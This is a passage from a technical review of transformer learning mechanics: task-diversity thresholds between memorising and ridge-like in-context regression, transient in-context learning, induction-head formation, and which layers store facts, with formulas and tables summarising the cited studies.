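The memorising estimator is better on the training tasks. If the prompt comes from w = +1 and every label is 1, this estimator gives 0.76 after one example and almost exactly 1 after ten, while ridge regression gives 0.5 and 0.91.

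With k memorised rules and inputs of any dimension, the memorising estimator is

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the p_i add up to one. Ridge regression uses

$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

where the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt and y lists their labels. No training rule appears in this formula.

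The memorising estimator is a mathematical version of the database picture. It stores one record for each training task, uses the prompt as a query, and returns a blend of the records that match best. Comparing a trained network with both estimators therefore shows whether the network has memorised its training tasks or learned a method for solving others like them.

### The task-diversity threshold

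Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew k rules at random, each defined by eight numbers, and kept the same set throughout training. Each training prompt contained up to 16 examples, generated from one of these rules with new inputs and noise. Their main model was an eight-layer transformer with the GPT-2 design, trained on 128 million prompts.

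With up to about 64 rules, the transformer's error closely matched the memorising estimator's. The transformer did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more rules, it began to outperform the memorising estimator on new tasks, and with enough rules it did about as well as ridge regression.

The researchers then gave the model more prompts for each rule without adding any rules. The extra prompts encouraged memorising when there were up to about 16,000 rules (2¹⁴). With about 33,000 rules (2¹⁵) or more, they moved the model's answers closer to ridge regression instead. Raventós and colleagues call the point at which the effect reverses the "task-diversity threshold". It stayed the same with larger batches and longer training.

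The result is surprising because the memorising estimator achieves the lowest possible training loss for any finite set of rules. Above the threshold, the model's training loss was higher than this minimum. This made it better at tasks it had never seen, so it met the operational definition of reasoning about linear rules.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer had stored all the rules but blurred them together, which would still fit the database picture. They replaced each record in the memorising estimator with a cloud of similar rules, and the transformer did better even when they chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. They also tested rules on a path between two training rules. Halfway along the path, the model trained on 32 rules did poorly, like the memorising estimator, while the model trained on 2¹⁵ rules did as well as ridge regression.

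The threshold rose only in proportion to the number of dimensions, from roughly 2¹⁴ rules for inputs of 8 numbers to roughly 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. The number of rules needed to fill the space densely grows exponentially with the dimension, so the model cannot have succeeded just by storing a rule close to every new one.

Model capacity also affects the threshold. A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² rules, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Widening the main model did not raise its threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the models less accurate.

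### How many tasks and prompts linear attention needs

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a similar transition mathematically for one layer of linear attention. In their theory, the input dimension D becomes very large, while the number of tasks k and the number of examples in a prompt N grow in proportion to D, and the number of training prompts P grows in proportion to D².

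These proportions reflect what the layer has to learn. Estimating a rule with D unknowns takes about D examples, and learning how rules vary in all D directions takes about D tasks. Fitting the layer's roughly D² weights takes about D² prompts. Some steps in the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with D = 100 agree closely with its results.

To measure memorising, Lu and colleagues subtract the model's error on its training tasks from its error on new ones. The gap is zero for ridge regression, which does equally well on both. For linear attention with very long prompts and very many of them, the gap is

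$$\left(1-\frac{k}{D}\right)\times c\quad\text{if } k<D,\qquad 0\quad\text{if } k>D,$$

where c is 1 when there is no noise and slightly more when there is a little. The transition therefore lies at k/D = 1. With 100 dimensions and 50 tasks, the gap is about 0.5, or half the error of a model that always answers 0.

The formula depends on how many dimensions the training tasks span. Fifty task vectors span at most 50 of the 100 dimensions, so on average half the squared length of a new random vector lies outside their span, in directions the layer hasn't learned to use. Once the tasks span the whole space, adding more doesn't help in this limit. With prompts of ordinary length the transition is smoother, and the gap shrinks in proportion to D/k when there are many tasks. The memorising estimator would need exponentially many tasks to close the same gap.

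This may not be the same transition that Raventós and colleagues found. Their thresholds also grow in proportion to D, but are about 2,000 times D instead of D. A single linear layer cannot compute the memorising estimator, because it applies the same matrix to every prompt and cannot weigh up a list of separate tasks. Its transition depends only on which directions the tasks cover. A deep transformer with enough capacity can memorise the tasks even when they cover every direction, so it may need far more of them before it stops memorising.

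### Memorising prompts and double descent

A model can also memorise individual prompts, including their noise. Lu and colleagues' theory covers this too, because it assumes that the layer trains on a fixed set of prompts until the loss is as low as possible. In the simplest case, with unlimited tasks, very long prompts and no penalty on the weights, the error on new tasks is

$$E=\begin{cases}1-\tau+\dfrac{\rho}{1-\tau} & \tau<1\\[2mm] \dfrac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau-1} & \tau>1,\end{cases}$$

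where τ = P/D² is the number of prompts per weight and ρ is the variance of the noise. For ρ = 0.01 this gives:

| Prompts per weight | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

As P grows, the error falls, rises without limit as P approaches D², and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. With fewer prompts than weights, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest weights is usually reasonable. When the two numbers are equal, only one setting fits, and it may need enormous weights to reproduce the noise. With more prompts than weights, the layer can't fit all the prompts exactly, so the noise starts to average out. A penalty on large weights lowers the peak.

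Lu and colleagues checked both results in networks with softmax attention and feed-forward layers. The largest number of prompts the models could fit grew roughly as D², with fitted exponents between 1.66 and 2.13 across architectures. In a model with two blocks of attention and feed-forward layers, the gap between old and new tasks approached zero when k was slightly below D. That is far below the thresholds in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, probably because Lu and colleagues' networks were smaller and were trained on far fewer prompts. Lu and colleagues do not expect double descent in large language models, which are trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

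Bai and Huang's exact solution also describes how the layer changes during training on a particular, finite set of prompts. They used ten-dimensional inputs and 100 examples in each prompt. With ten training prompts, the training loss quickly fell close to zero, but the loss on new prompts rose. The weights started at zero, so the untrained layer answered 0 every time, and training made it do worse than that on new prompts. With 100 training prompts, the loss on new prompts fell steadily. The outcome changed gradually as the number of prompts increased, unlike the sharp transition in Lu and colleagues' infinite limit.

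Each prompt in Bai and Huang's data has its own rule, so they call the number of prompts "task diversity". Their experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of too few tasks from the effect of too few prompts. The shortage of prompts may be the main cause of the failure, because ten prompts are far too few to determine the layer's 110 weights, while ten tasks are just enough to span ten dimensions.

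### Which directions the tasks cover

The number of training tasks can be a misleading measure of diversity if the tasks all resemble one another. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines diversity by the directions that tasks cover. In the paper's model, the training tasks come from several groups, each occupying its own low-dimensional subspace, such as a line or a plane.

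Suppose each rule consists of three numbers, and every training rule has the form (a, 0, 0) or (0, b, 0). The rule (1, 1, 0) never occurs in training, but it is the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which could. Kwon and colleagues proved that the best linear-attention layer for such data handles any such combination, given long enough prompts. For a rule such as (1, 1, 1), the layer gets the first two numbers right but leaves out the third.

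In general, if the training subspaces together span q dimensions and the test rules lie at an angle θ to that span, the expected squared error is

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2.$$

With q = 10 and no noise, the error is 0 for tasks within the span, 2.5 for tasks at 30 degrees to it, and 10 for tasks at 90 degrees, where the layer does no better than always answering 0. This geometry is consistent with Lu and colleagues' transition, where too few training tasks leave part of the space uncovered.

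Transformers with the GPT-2 design showed the same pattern, which also held for some nonlinear functions. A model trained on multiples of three cosine waves, one wave per prompt, could fit sums of the three waves, but a model trained on only one wave could not.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that in-context learning appears to work outside the training distribution only because the successful test tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. They call the failure outside the span a fundamental limitation. But even a perfect statistician who knew the training distribution would ignore directions that no training rule used. The failure shows that a model relies on its training data to learn which rules are possible, but not that it retrieves stored rules. The memorising estimator would fail within the span too, because it averages the training rules with positive weights that add up to one,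 so it cannot form a sum such as (1, 1, 0) from (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

Diversity can also speed up training. When two groups of tasks share some directions, those directions appear in twice as many prompts and the layer learns them first. This makes its value weight grow, which helps it learn the remaining directions quickly. Using an approximation for small initial weights, Kwon and colleagues calculated that overlap can shorten the initial plateau by up to 17%, compared with drawing all the rules evenly from the same overall span. A GPT-2 model trained on a mixture of ordinary and sparse regression likewise first learned the sparse rules, which used only half of the input numbers, and the ordinary rules soon afterwards.

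### How in-context learning can fade

A model's strategy can change as training continues, even when the tasks stay the same. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data that a model could predict either from the prompt (in-context learning) or from its weights (in-weights learning). In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to in-weights learning, in models of various sizes and on several datasets. The training loss kept falling during this shift, so it did not reveal that the models were losing their ability to learn from new prompts.

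The same happens in regression. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sets of between 1 and 32,768 rules with eight numbers each, and also on an unlimited supply. The results depended on the number of rules:

| Number of training rules | What happened during training |
|---|---|
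| Very few | The model went directly to the memorising estimator |
| 16 to 128 | It approached ridge regression, then turned towards memorising |
| 182 and 256 | It ended between the two |
| 362 or more | It went to ridge regression and stayed there |

In the second group, the error on new tasks fell almost to the level of ridge regression before rising again. Carroll and colleagues also looked for the main ways the models' answers varied across all the training runs, without using either estimator in the analysis. The second most important pattern of variation followed the difference between memorising and ridge regression.

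Models trained on more rules take longer to start moving away from ridge regression. In Raventós and colleagues' smaller transformer, the time at which the answers came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as k^0.47, where k is the number of rules, so four times as many rules took about twice as long. This relationship broke down near the threshold. Above the threshold, the answers were still moving towards ridge regression when training ended, even when the researchers trained the model for four times as long.

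Unlike an ordinary database, a model trained on the same rules can end up with different strategies depending on how long it trains. Sometimes it keeps the general strategy, the one that works on new tasks, only if training stops early.

### Strategies that compete and share parts

If in-weights learning eventually gives a lower loss, it is not obvious why in-context learning appears at all. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) investigates this question by examining the internals of a two-layer transformer with attention but no feed-forward layers.

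Each prompt showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image for the model to label. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third, so the model could copy that image's label. Each of the 12,800 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise each character's label.

The researchers told the two strategies apart by changing the prompts in ways that never occurred in training. When they swapped the two labels, a model that relied on the prompt would give the swapped label, while one that relied on its weights would give the original. Early in training, the model followed the prompt. After a long period in which both strategies were present, it switched to the memorised label.

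In its final strategy, the model had memorised which label belonged to each character, but could use that knowledge only to choose between the labels in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the model did little better than chance. When the correct label was there but next to the wrong image, the model chose it over the other label in the prompt 98.7% of the time.

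Both strategies use the same second layer. In the early strategy, the first layer copies information about each image to the position of its label. The second layer then finds the label whose image matches the final one and copies that label to the output. In the later strategy, each position in the first layer attends to itself. The second layer still copies a matching label, but it uses the memorised pairings to match the final image directly with the label.

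Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different stages of the same training run. Once the early strategy had formed, replacing the second layer with its fully trained version at any point barely changed the model's behaviour. When they instead kept the embeddings and first layer from one stage, the model's strategy stopped changing, even though the second layer continued to develop.

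The two strategies therefore help each other as well as compete. In this setup, in-context learning could not form quickly on its own. As the memorising strategy slowly developed, it produced a second layer that in-context learning could use. In-context learning then dominated until the first layer changed. If memorising developed too quickly, in-context learning did not emerge at all.

The fading of in-context learning can also be avoided. When one of the labelled images was identical to the final image, rather than another drawing of the same character, memorising lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning lasted. These experiments show that a model can use largely the same parts to retrieve from its weights and to work from the prompt. But they used one small network and a task with only two labels, so they do not establish that other models share parts in the same way.

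### Fit against complexity

Carroll and colleagues offer a more general explanation, based on a trade-off between loss and complexity. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where a simple model is preferable when there are few data, and a complex but more accurate one becomes preferable as the data accumulate. Let Δℓ be the memorising solution's advantage in loss and Δλ its extra complexity. To a first approximation, Bayesian inference on P training prompts favours memorising once

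$$\frac{P}{\ln P}>\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

Suppose memorising adds 50 to the complexity and lowers the loss by 0.01. Memorising then becomes preferable after about 55,000 prompts. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001, the switch takes about 670,000 prompts. Adding tasks should delay the switch, because memorising more rules takes more complexity and lowers the loss by less.

To check this, Carroll and colleagues measured their trained models' complexity with the local learning coefficient, which estimates how many parameters a solution effectively uses by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The memorising models' coefficient increased with the number of rules and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where fading began. But it stopped rising above 32 rules. The theory did not predict this, and it may mean that the models trained on more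 than 32 rules had memorised them only partially.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turned the same trade-off into a quantitative prediction. It studied linear regression, a classification task and a guessing game in which each prompt is a series of balls drawn from an urn. In the guessing game, the memorising strategy works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. The general strategy counts the balls of each colour and adds one to each count. If there are eight colours and five of the first ten balls are red, it puts the chance that the next ball is red at 6/18, or one in three.

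They assumed that the network's answer is always a mixture of the two strategies' answers. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), with

$$\eta=\gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here t is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the memorising strategy's advantage in loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general strategies. The researchers estimated each complexity by compressing a program for the strategy together with the data it needs. Early in training the second term dominates, so the simpler strategy gets more weight. The first term grows with training and eventually favours memorising. Only α, β and γ are free to vary.

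Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these three numbers to part of the results from 11 training runs, then predicted the networks' answers at other stages and with other numbers of tasks, without looking at the weights. Across many combinations of network width, prompt length and task dimension, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the regression answers. In classification, its predictions had an average agreement score of 0.92 with the networks' answers. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorised more readily, and the formula captured this with a smaller penalty on complexity.

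This is strong evidence that the two strategies are enough to describe the networks' behaviour on their training tasks, but weaker evidence about the cause. The length of a compressed program may not reflect how hard it is to build the same procedure out of attention, and a network can produce answers that look like a mixture of two strategies without containing them separately. Wurgaft and colleagues accept that their complexity measure is crude, and they did not model answers to new tasks.

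The formula also predicts when memorising takes over. Setting η to zero gives a time proportional to

$$\left(\frac{K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}}{\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio in brackets would multiply the switching time by four. In the urn task, the measured switching time did grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measurements departed from the predicted curve.

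On this account, the task-diversity threshold may be partly an effect of limited training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, even with many urns, the networks kept moving slowly towards memorising. They dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the threshold, more training moves networks away from memorising. But their main evidence comes from the urn task, whereas Raventós and colleagues studied regression and saw no movement towards memorising in their longest runs. Carroll and colleagues saw none above their threshold either, although their theory predicts that models should always end up memorising. They leave open whether the models lacked capacity, needed more training or had lost the ability to change. Gradient descent may also not follow the Bayesian trade-off closely enough.

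Longer experiments may not show whether the threshold is permanent or the switch to memorising comes very late, because in either case a network could still be using the general strategy when training stops. As the number of tasks grows, the two strategies give nearly the same answers, so memorising has almost no advantage and the predicted switching time approaches infinity.

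## Why simple associations are learned before the use of context

The image-labelling network learned to copy from its prompt before it relied on memorised labels. Language models usually learn in the opposite order, first learning which words commonly follow one another and only later making much use of the rest of the prompt. The order probably differs because a word pair such as "of the" appears constantly in ordinary text, whereas each of the labelling network's many pairings was rare.

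### How an induction head copies from the prompt

An induction head completes the pattern "a b ... a" with b. Suppose an article introduces Mira Holt and later repeats "Mira". A model with two attention layers can use them to predict "Holt", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies a transformed version of the token there. The position of "Holt" then contains "Holt" and a mark showing that the previous token was "Mira". In the second layer, the final "Mira" produces a query that matches this mark, so an attention head attends to the position of "Holt" and copies that token to the output.

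In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied how training builds this circuit. Their sequences were 256 characters long and mostly followed the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's plays. The exceptions were a few characters called triggers. Within a sequence, each trigger was always followed by the same partner, chosen at random for that sequence. The model could learn the ordinary pairs from the training data as a whole, but it had to find a trigger's partner in the current sequence. From a trigger's second appearance onwards, a two-layer transformer predicted the partner correctly more than 99% of the time if all sequences had the same triggers, and 95% of the time if the triggers varied. A one-layer transformer was correct about 55% of the time.

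The circuit needs three matrices, each a sum of outer products like those that store facts:

$$W_1=\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^{\top},\qquad W_2=\sum_k e_k\,\tilde e_k^{\top},\qquad W_3=\sum_k u_k\,v_k^{\top}.$$

Here p_t is the embedding of position t, e_k is the embedding of token k, and ẽ_k marks that the previous token was k. The second layer copies the vector v_k when it attends to token k, and u_k represents k as an answer. W₁ makes each position attend to the one before it, W₂ matches a token with its mark, and W₃ turns the copied token into a prediction.

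### The last step comes first

Bietti and colleagues tracked these matrices in a simplified transformer with fixed embeddings and a single linear feed-forward layer. The model learned the ordinary letter pairs first. It then built the induction head in roughly reverse order, starting with W₃, followed by W₂ and W₁. When they froze some matrices for the first 300 steps, W₁ and W₂ learned nothing unless W₃ had learned first. W₃ could learn by itself, but the model's predictions remained poor until the other two had learned too.

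Attention starts out almost uniform, so the second layer passes on an average of the whole sequence. This average is a weak basis for a prediction, but it always includes the trigger's partner, while other characters are no more common than usual. Over many sequences, gradient descent therefore strengthens the link in W₃ between each character in the prompt and the same character as an answer. Once these links exist, attending to the right position makes the right answer more probable, which gives W₂ and then W₁ a useful gradient. Bietti and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting with unlimited data, one gradient step on each matrix in this order is enough to build the circuit.

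The circuit formed more slowly when the training data used few triggers, when the triggers were rare, and when they varied between sequences. If the partners in training followed ordinary letter-pair frequencies, the model was less accurate on unusual partners. Choosing the partners evenly from all the characters avoided this.

### Is copying from the prompt retrieval?

The second layer of an induction head is very close to a database lookup, except that the record is in the prompt and the weights contain only the procedure for finding it. The name "Mira Holt" need not appear in the training data. An induction head meets the operational definition of reasoning because it gives right answers that training did not supply, although copying is about the simplest task that would qualify.

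How general the copying procedure is depends on training. In experiments with fixed triggers, the head responded only to those triggers, so the model had in effect memorised a list of keys to look up. When the triggers varied, the head responded to any repeated character. Even then, W₂ has a separate term for each character, so the general copying procedure is still made of stored associations.

Some induction heads do more than copy. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traced one that collects the tokens that followed earlier appearances of the current token and turns them into probabilities. If b has followed a three times in the prompt and c has followed it once, the head predicts b with 75% probability and c with 25%. Neither number is in the weights or the prompt, so the head has to calculate them.

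### A recall task with a common distraction

In real text, the answer that depends on context often competes with a common word that also fits. After "John gave a book to", the next word could be "Mary" if the prompt mentions her, but "the" is always plausible. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) added such competition to the recall task in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*.

They used the same 65 characters, the same Shakespeare statistics and a context of 256 tokens, with one fixed trigger. They also added a 66th token, which they call noise, to stand in for "the". In each sequence, the trigger had a randomly chosen partner, and each time the trigger appeared, the next token was either the partner or the noise token, with probability 0.5 each. Every sequence ended with the trigger, and the model had to predict the next token. The best possible prediction gave the partner and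 the noise token a probability of one half each. The model can learn to predict the noise token from the last token alone, but it needs the rest of the sequence to predict the partner.

A two-layer transformer learned the noise first, giving the noise token a probability close to 1 within about five steps. The induction head developed more slowly, and the noise token's probability then settled near 0.5.

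By the end of training, different parts of the network produced the correct partner and the noise. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer from the trained model, the average probability of the correct partner rose to about 0.98. When they removed the first feed-forward layer instead, the model mostly predicted noise. The second attention layer had learned to attend to places where the partner came after the trigger and to ignore places where the noise did, even though the noise was the right prediction half the time in training. A model first trained on clean data attended to every token after a trigger, and learned to ignore the noise only with further training on noisy data.

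### Why the gradient favours the common answer

Chen and colleagues explained this order by calculating the gradient at the very start of training. They used a simpler model, with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer side by side. All the weights start at zero, so attention is uniform and every answer is equally probable. If N is the number of ordinary characters and α is the probability of noise, the expected gradients give the following approximate signals:

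| Link to be learned | Where | Strength | With N = 65 and α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the trigger to noise | Feed-forward layer | α | 0.5 |
| From any character in the prompt to noise | Value matrix | α/N | 0.008 |
| From a character in the prompt to the same character as the answer | Value matrix | (1 − α)²/N² | 0.00006 |
| From the trigger to the right position | Query and key matrices | 0 | 0 |

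The feed-forward layer gets a strong, consistent training signal because it receives the trigger as input in every sequence and the answer is noise half the time. The value matrix receives an average of the whole sequence, and each character makes up only about 1/N of that average.

The signal for copying, measured as the advantage of the right character over the others, is weaker still. The trigger makes up about 1/N of the sequence, and its partner follows it with probability 1 − α, which gives the partner an extra share of about (1 − α)/N. The partner is the answer with probability 1 − α, and any particular character is the partner in only one sequence out of N. The signal is the product of these factors, (1 − α)²/N². The query and key matrices have no gradient at first, because where the model attends doesn't affect its output while the value matrix is zero.

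Random variation between sequences widens the gap. The feed-forward layer can learn the noise from a number of sequences that grows only logarithmically with N, while the value matrix needs a number roughly proportional to N to predict the noise reliably. Chen and colleagues then showed that, with unlimited data, one more training step after the feed-forward layer has learned the noise makes the model attend to positions just after the trigger and give less weight to those containing noise.

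The calculation assumes for simplicity that all characters are equally common, that their embeddings are exactly orthogonal, and that each position already contains information about the previous token, so the model doesn't have to learn the first half of the induction head. It also covers only the first steps of training.

The most important assumption in the proof that attention avoids noise is that the noise token is rarer in the prompt than the ordinary characters. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result reverses if the noise token is more common. "The" is the most common word in English, so the proof does not cover the case that motivates it. The argument for why the common association is learned first does not have this problem.

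### "Madrid is located in"

Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in the 16-layer Pythia-1B. They used an existing technique called LASER, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler approximation that keeps only the strongest of its independent patterns. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", they kept 1.25% of the patterns in the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer. The probabilities of the five leading words changed as follows:

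| Next word | Full model | After rank reduction |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

The full model continued with "the north of Spain", which is grammatical but wrong, since Madrid is in central Spain. After the change, the output was "Spain". The order of learning matched the small experiment. "The" became a likely answer after about ten training steps, well before "Spain" did. In Pythia models with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters, rank reduction also lowered the probability of "the" relative to the right answers on 20 other factual prompts.

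Under the operational definition, this example is recall, because the prompt does not include Madrid's location and the model has to get it from its weights, which makes it in-weights learning. Chen and colleagues count it as reasoning, although they accept that one could see it as retrieval. They define a distributional association as one that depends only on the last token, and in-context reasoning as a prediction that depends on several, and "Spain" depends on both "Madrid" and "in". The experiment shows a common stored association hiding a less common one. It also suggests that the fact about Madrid does not depend on most of the last feed-forward layer's input matrix, but the fact could still be in an earlier feed-forward layer.

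Their other test is better evidence about the use of context, because the answer is in the prompt. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the model should choose the name that appears only once. On 100 such sentences, after 14,000 training steps, rank reduction raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3.

The benefit does not extend reliably to harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the language model Phi-3 improved from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example, but fell from 82.7% to 82.3% with eight. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight. Even the gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers searched for the layer and the amount of reduction that worked best in each case. A few extra examples in the prompt helped much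 more than removing part of the network.

### Later work on the order of learning

Attention can also learn late in models without a separate feed-forward layer. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, analysed a model that has to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, when only labelled examples reveal which symbol matters. Its prediction is

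$$f=\sum_i \beta_i\gamma_i-1,$$

where γ_i is the share of attention on symbol i and β_i is an output weight. The shares always add up to one. If all the output weights are equal, moving attention from one symbol to another leaves the prediction unchanged, so attention has no gradient to follow.

They proved that training only the attention weights or only the output weights fails for at least one choice of symbol, and so does one attention step followed by training the output. What works is one output step, one attention step and then further training of the output. They compared these schedules with ordinary joint training on six tasks, averaging over 50 runs. The first five rows below give test accuracy:

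| Task | Attention first | Output, attention, output | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a symbol | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contains either of two symbols | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contains both of two symbols | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Has an even number of switches between two letters | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall of pairs from the prompt | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regression from one informative position (test loss) | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

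The exception is the task that requires both symbols, where training attention alone reached 0.94. That model had four heads with random output weights, so some heads may have favoured a target symbol from the start. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the order matters most in small, narrow models. The output weights in their experiments combine the value matrix with the final layer, so the result supports Bietti and colleagues' finding that W₃ has to be learned before the matrices that direct attention, but it is not direct evidence about feed-forward layers.

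A model can learn word frequencies even before it learns word pairs. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a model with one layer of attention and no feed-forward layer. The embeddings and output weights first learned how common each token was. Attention hardly changed during this stage, and the model made the same prediction for every prompt. Attention then shifted towards the most common token, which the researchers call focus. As the embeddings of rarer tokens separated from that token's embedding, the rarer tokens attended to it less, which the researchers call dilution. Small differences among the remaining tokens then started the cycle again.

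In an experiment where four tokens made up 75%, 19%, 5% and 1% of the data, the model learned them roughly one after another. On two collections of real text, attention likewise favoured tokens such as "the", "a" and spaces at first, then shifted away from them. The theory covers a single layer with one attention head.

Transformers also learn to use context in stages. In the main task of *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026), each token depended on the previous 12, which formed three groups of decreasing influence. At first, all three attention heads attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and eventually each head had its own. During training, the model's predictions came close to those of a model limited to four previous tokens, then eight, then 12. With less training data,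 the model completed fewer of these stages. Linear attention similarly learns the components of a regression problem one at a time, from largest to smallest.

### Do feed-forward layers store and attention layers reason?

Results on the noisy recall task fit the popular view that feed-forward layers in transformers store knowledge and attention layers reason. Other experiments support the claim about feed-forward layers. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on text that included a repeated passage. With the attention heads frozen, the model still memorised about 40 tokens of the passage on average when it appeared once in every 10,000 examples, 80% as many as with all weights trainable. With the feed-forward layers frozen, the model could not memorise the passage. In small transformers built for factual recall, *MLPs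 are Hebbians* (2026) changed the stored facts by replacing the feed-forward layer, without further training.

Transformers tend to divide the labour this way, but the architecture does not require it. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti removed the feed-forward layers before training, the transformer still learned the noise association, apparently in its attention matrices. They proved for a simplified case that one matrix can hold both kinds of information, with the noise in its weakest pattern. Either component can also select the right fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives two designs for the same recall task, one with uniform attention and a feed-forward layer that makes the selection, and one in which attention heads make it without any feed-forward layer.

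Large models also differ in where they store facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists evidence for storage in both attention and feed-forward layers. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues scrambled the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the output of one layer at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. The early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, while the early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen.

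The evidence for Qwen is less clear than for the other models. In a second test, which blocked the recovery through one type of layer, blocking attention had little effect. A third test, which switched off several layers completely, again suggested that attention matters. Early attention layers could also matter because they combine several tokens into a name, even if they store no facts about it.

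In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested both halves of the summary by freezing parts of a transformer at their random starting values. The tasks included finding a value in the prompt and memorising about 262,000 random pairs.

| What the model could train | Retrieval from the prompt | Random pairs memorised | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
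|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 2.98 |
| Everything except feed-forward layers | 100% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Everything except queries and keys | 97% | 69% | 2.25 |
| Everything except a random, fixed attention pattern | 11% | 67% | 2.18 |

Retrieval from the prompt needed attention that responds to the input, but not trained feed-forward layers. Even the queries and keys could stay untrained, because the embeddings that feed into them could adapt. Memorising depended most on the feed-forward layers, but training the queries and keys also helped. Freezing them removed only 8% of the trainable parameters, yet the model lost 31% of the pairs.

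Arithmetic is the clearest exception to the summary. The model with a random, fixed attention pattern learned to add ten-digit numbers and correctly solved all 4,000 test problems, none of which were in its training data. Its attention layers mixed positions the same way regardless of the digits, so the feed-forward layers must have done most of the calculation.

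## How initialisation and weight decay decide between memorising and composing

Initialisation scale and weight decay, both chosen before training, help determine whether a transformer memorises its training examples or learns the rule behind them. Initialisation scale is the typical size of the random starting weights, and weight decay is a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. Neither changes the training data, so if the model worked like a database, neither should affect what it contains.

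### The anchor-function task

Much of the evidence comes from a task built on anchor functions. Each prompt contains a key and two anchors, each of which stands for a fixed function. The right answer comes from applying the first anchor's function to the key and the second's to the result, so the target for the prompt (k, a, b) is g_b(g_a(k)), where g_a is the function for anchor a. Training leaves out some pairs of anchors, but every anchor appears in other pairs.

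In a tiny version, the keys are 0, 1 and 2. Anchor A swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 2 alone. Anchor B adds 1, with 2 going back to 0. For the prompt (0, A, B), A turns 0 into 1 and B turns 1 into 2, so the answer is 2. The full set of answers is as follows:

| Key | A then A | A then B | B then A | B then B (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

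A model can fit the first three columns by storing a separate table for each pair of anchors, nine entries in all, but it then has no entries for the last column. It can instead learn one function for each anchor, with three entries each, and apply the functions in turn, so that six entries cover all 12 cases. Only one choice of A and B fits the nine training cases, so the training data are enough to fill in the last column. The difference in entries grows with the size of the task. With eight anchors and 16 keys, the separate tables need 1,024 entries and the reusable functions need 128.

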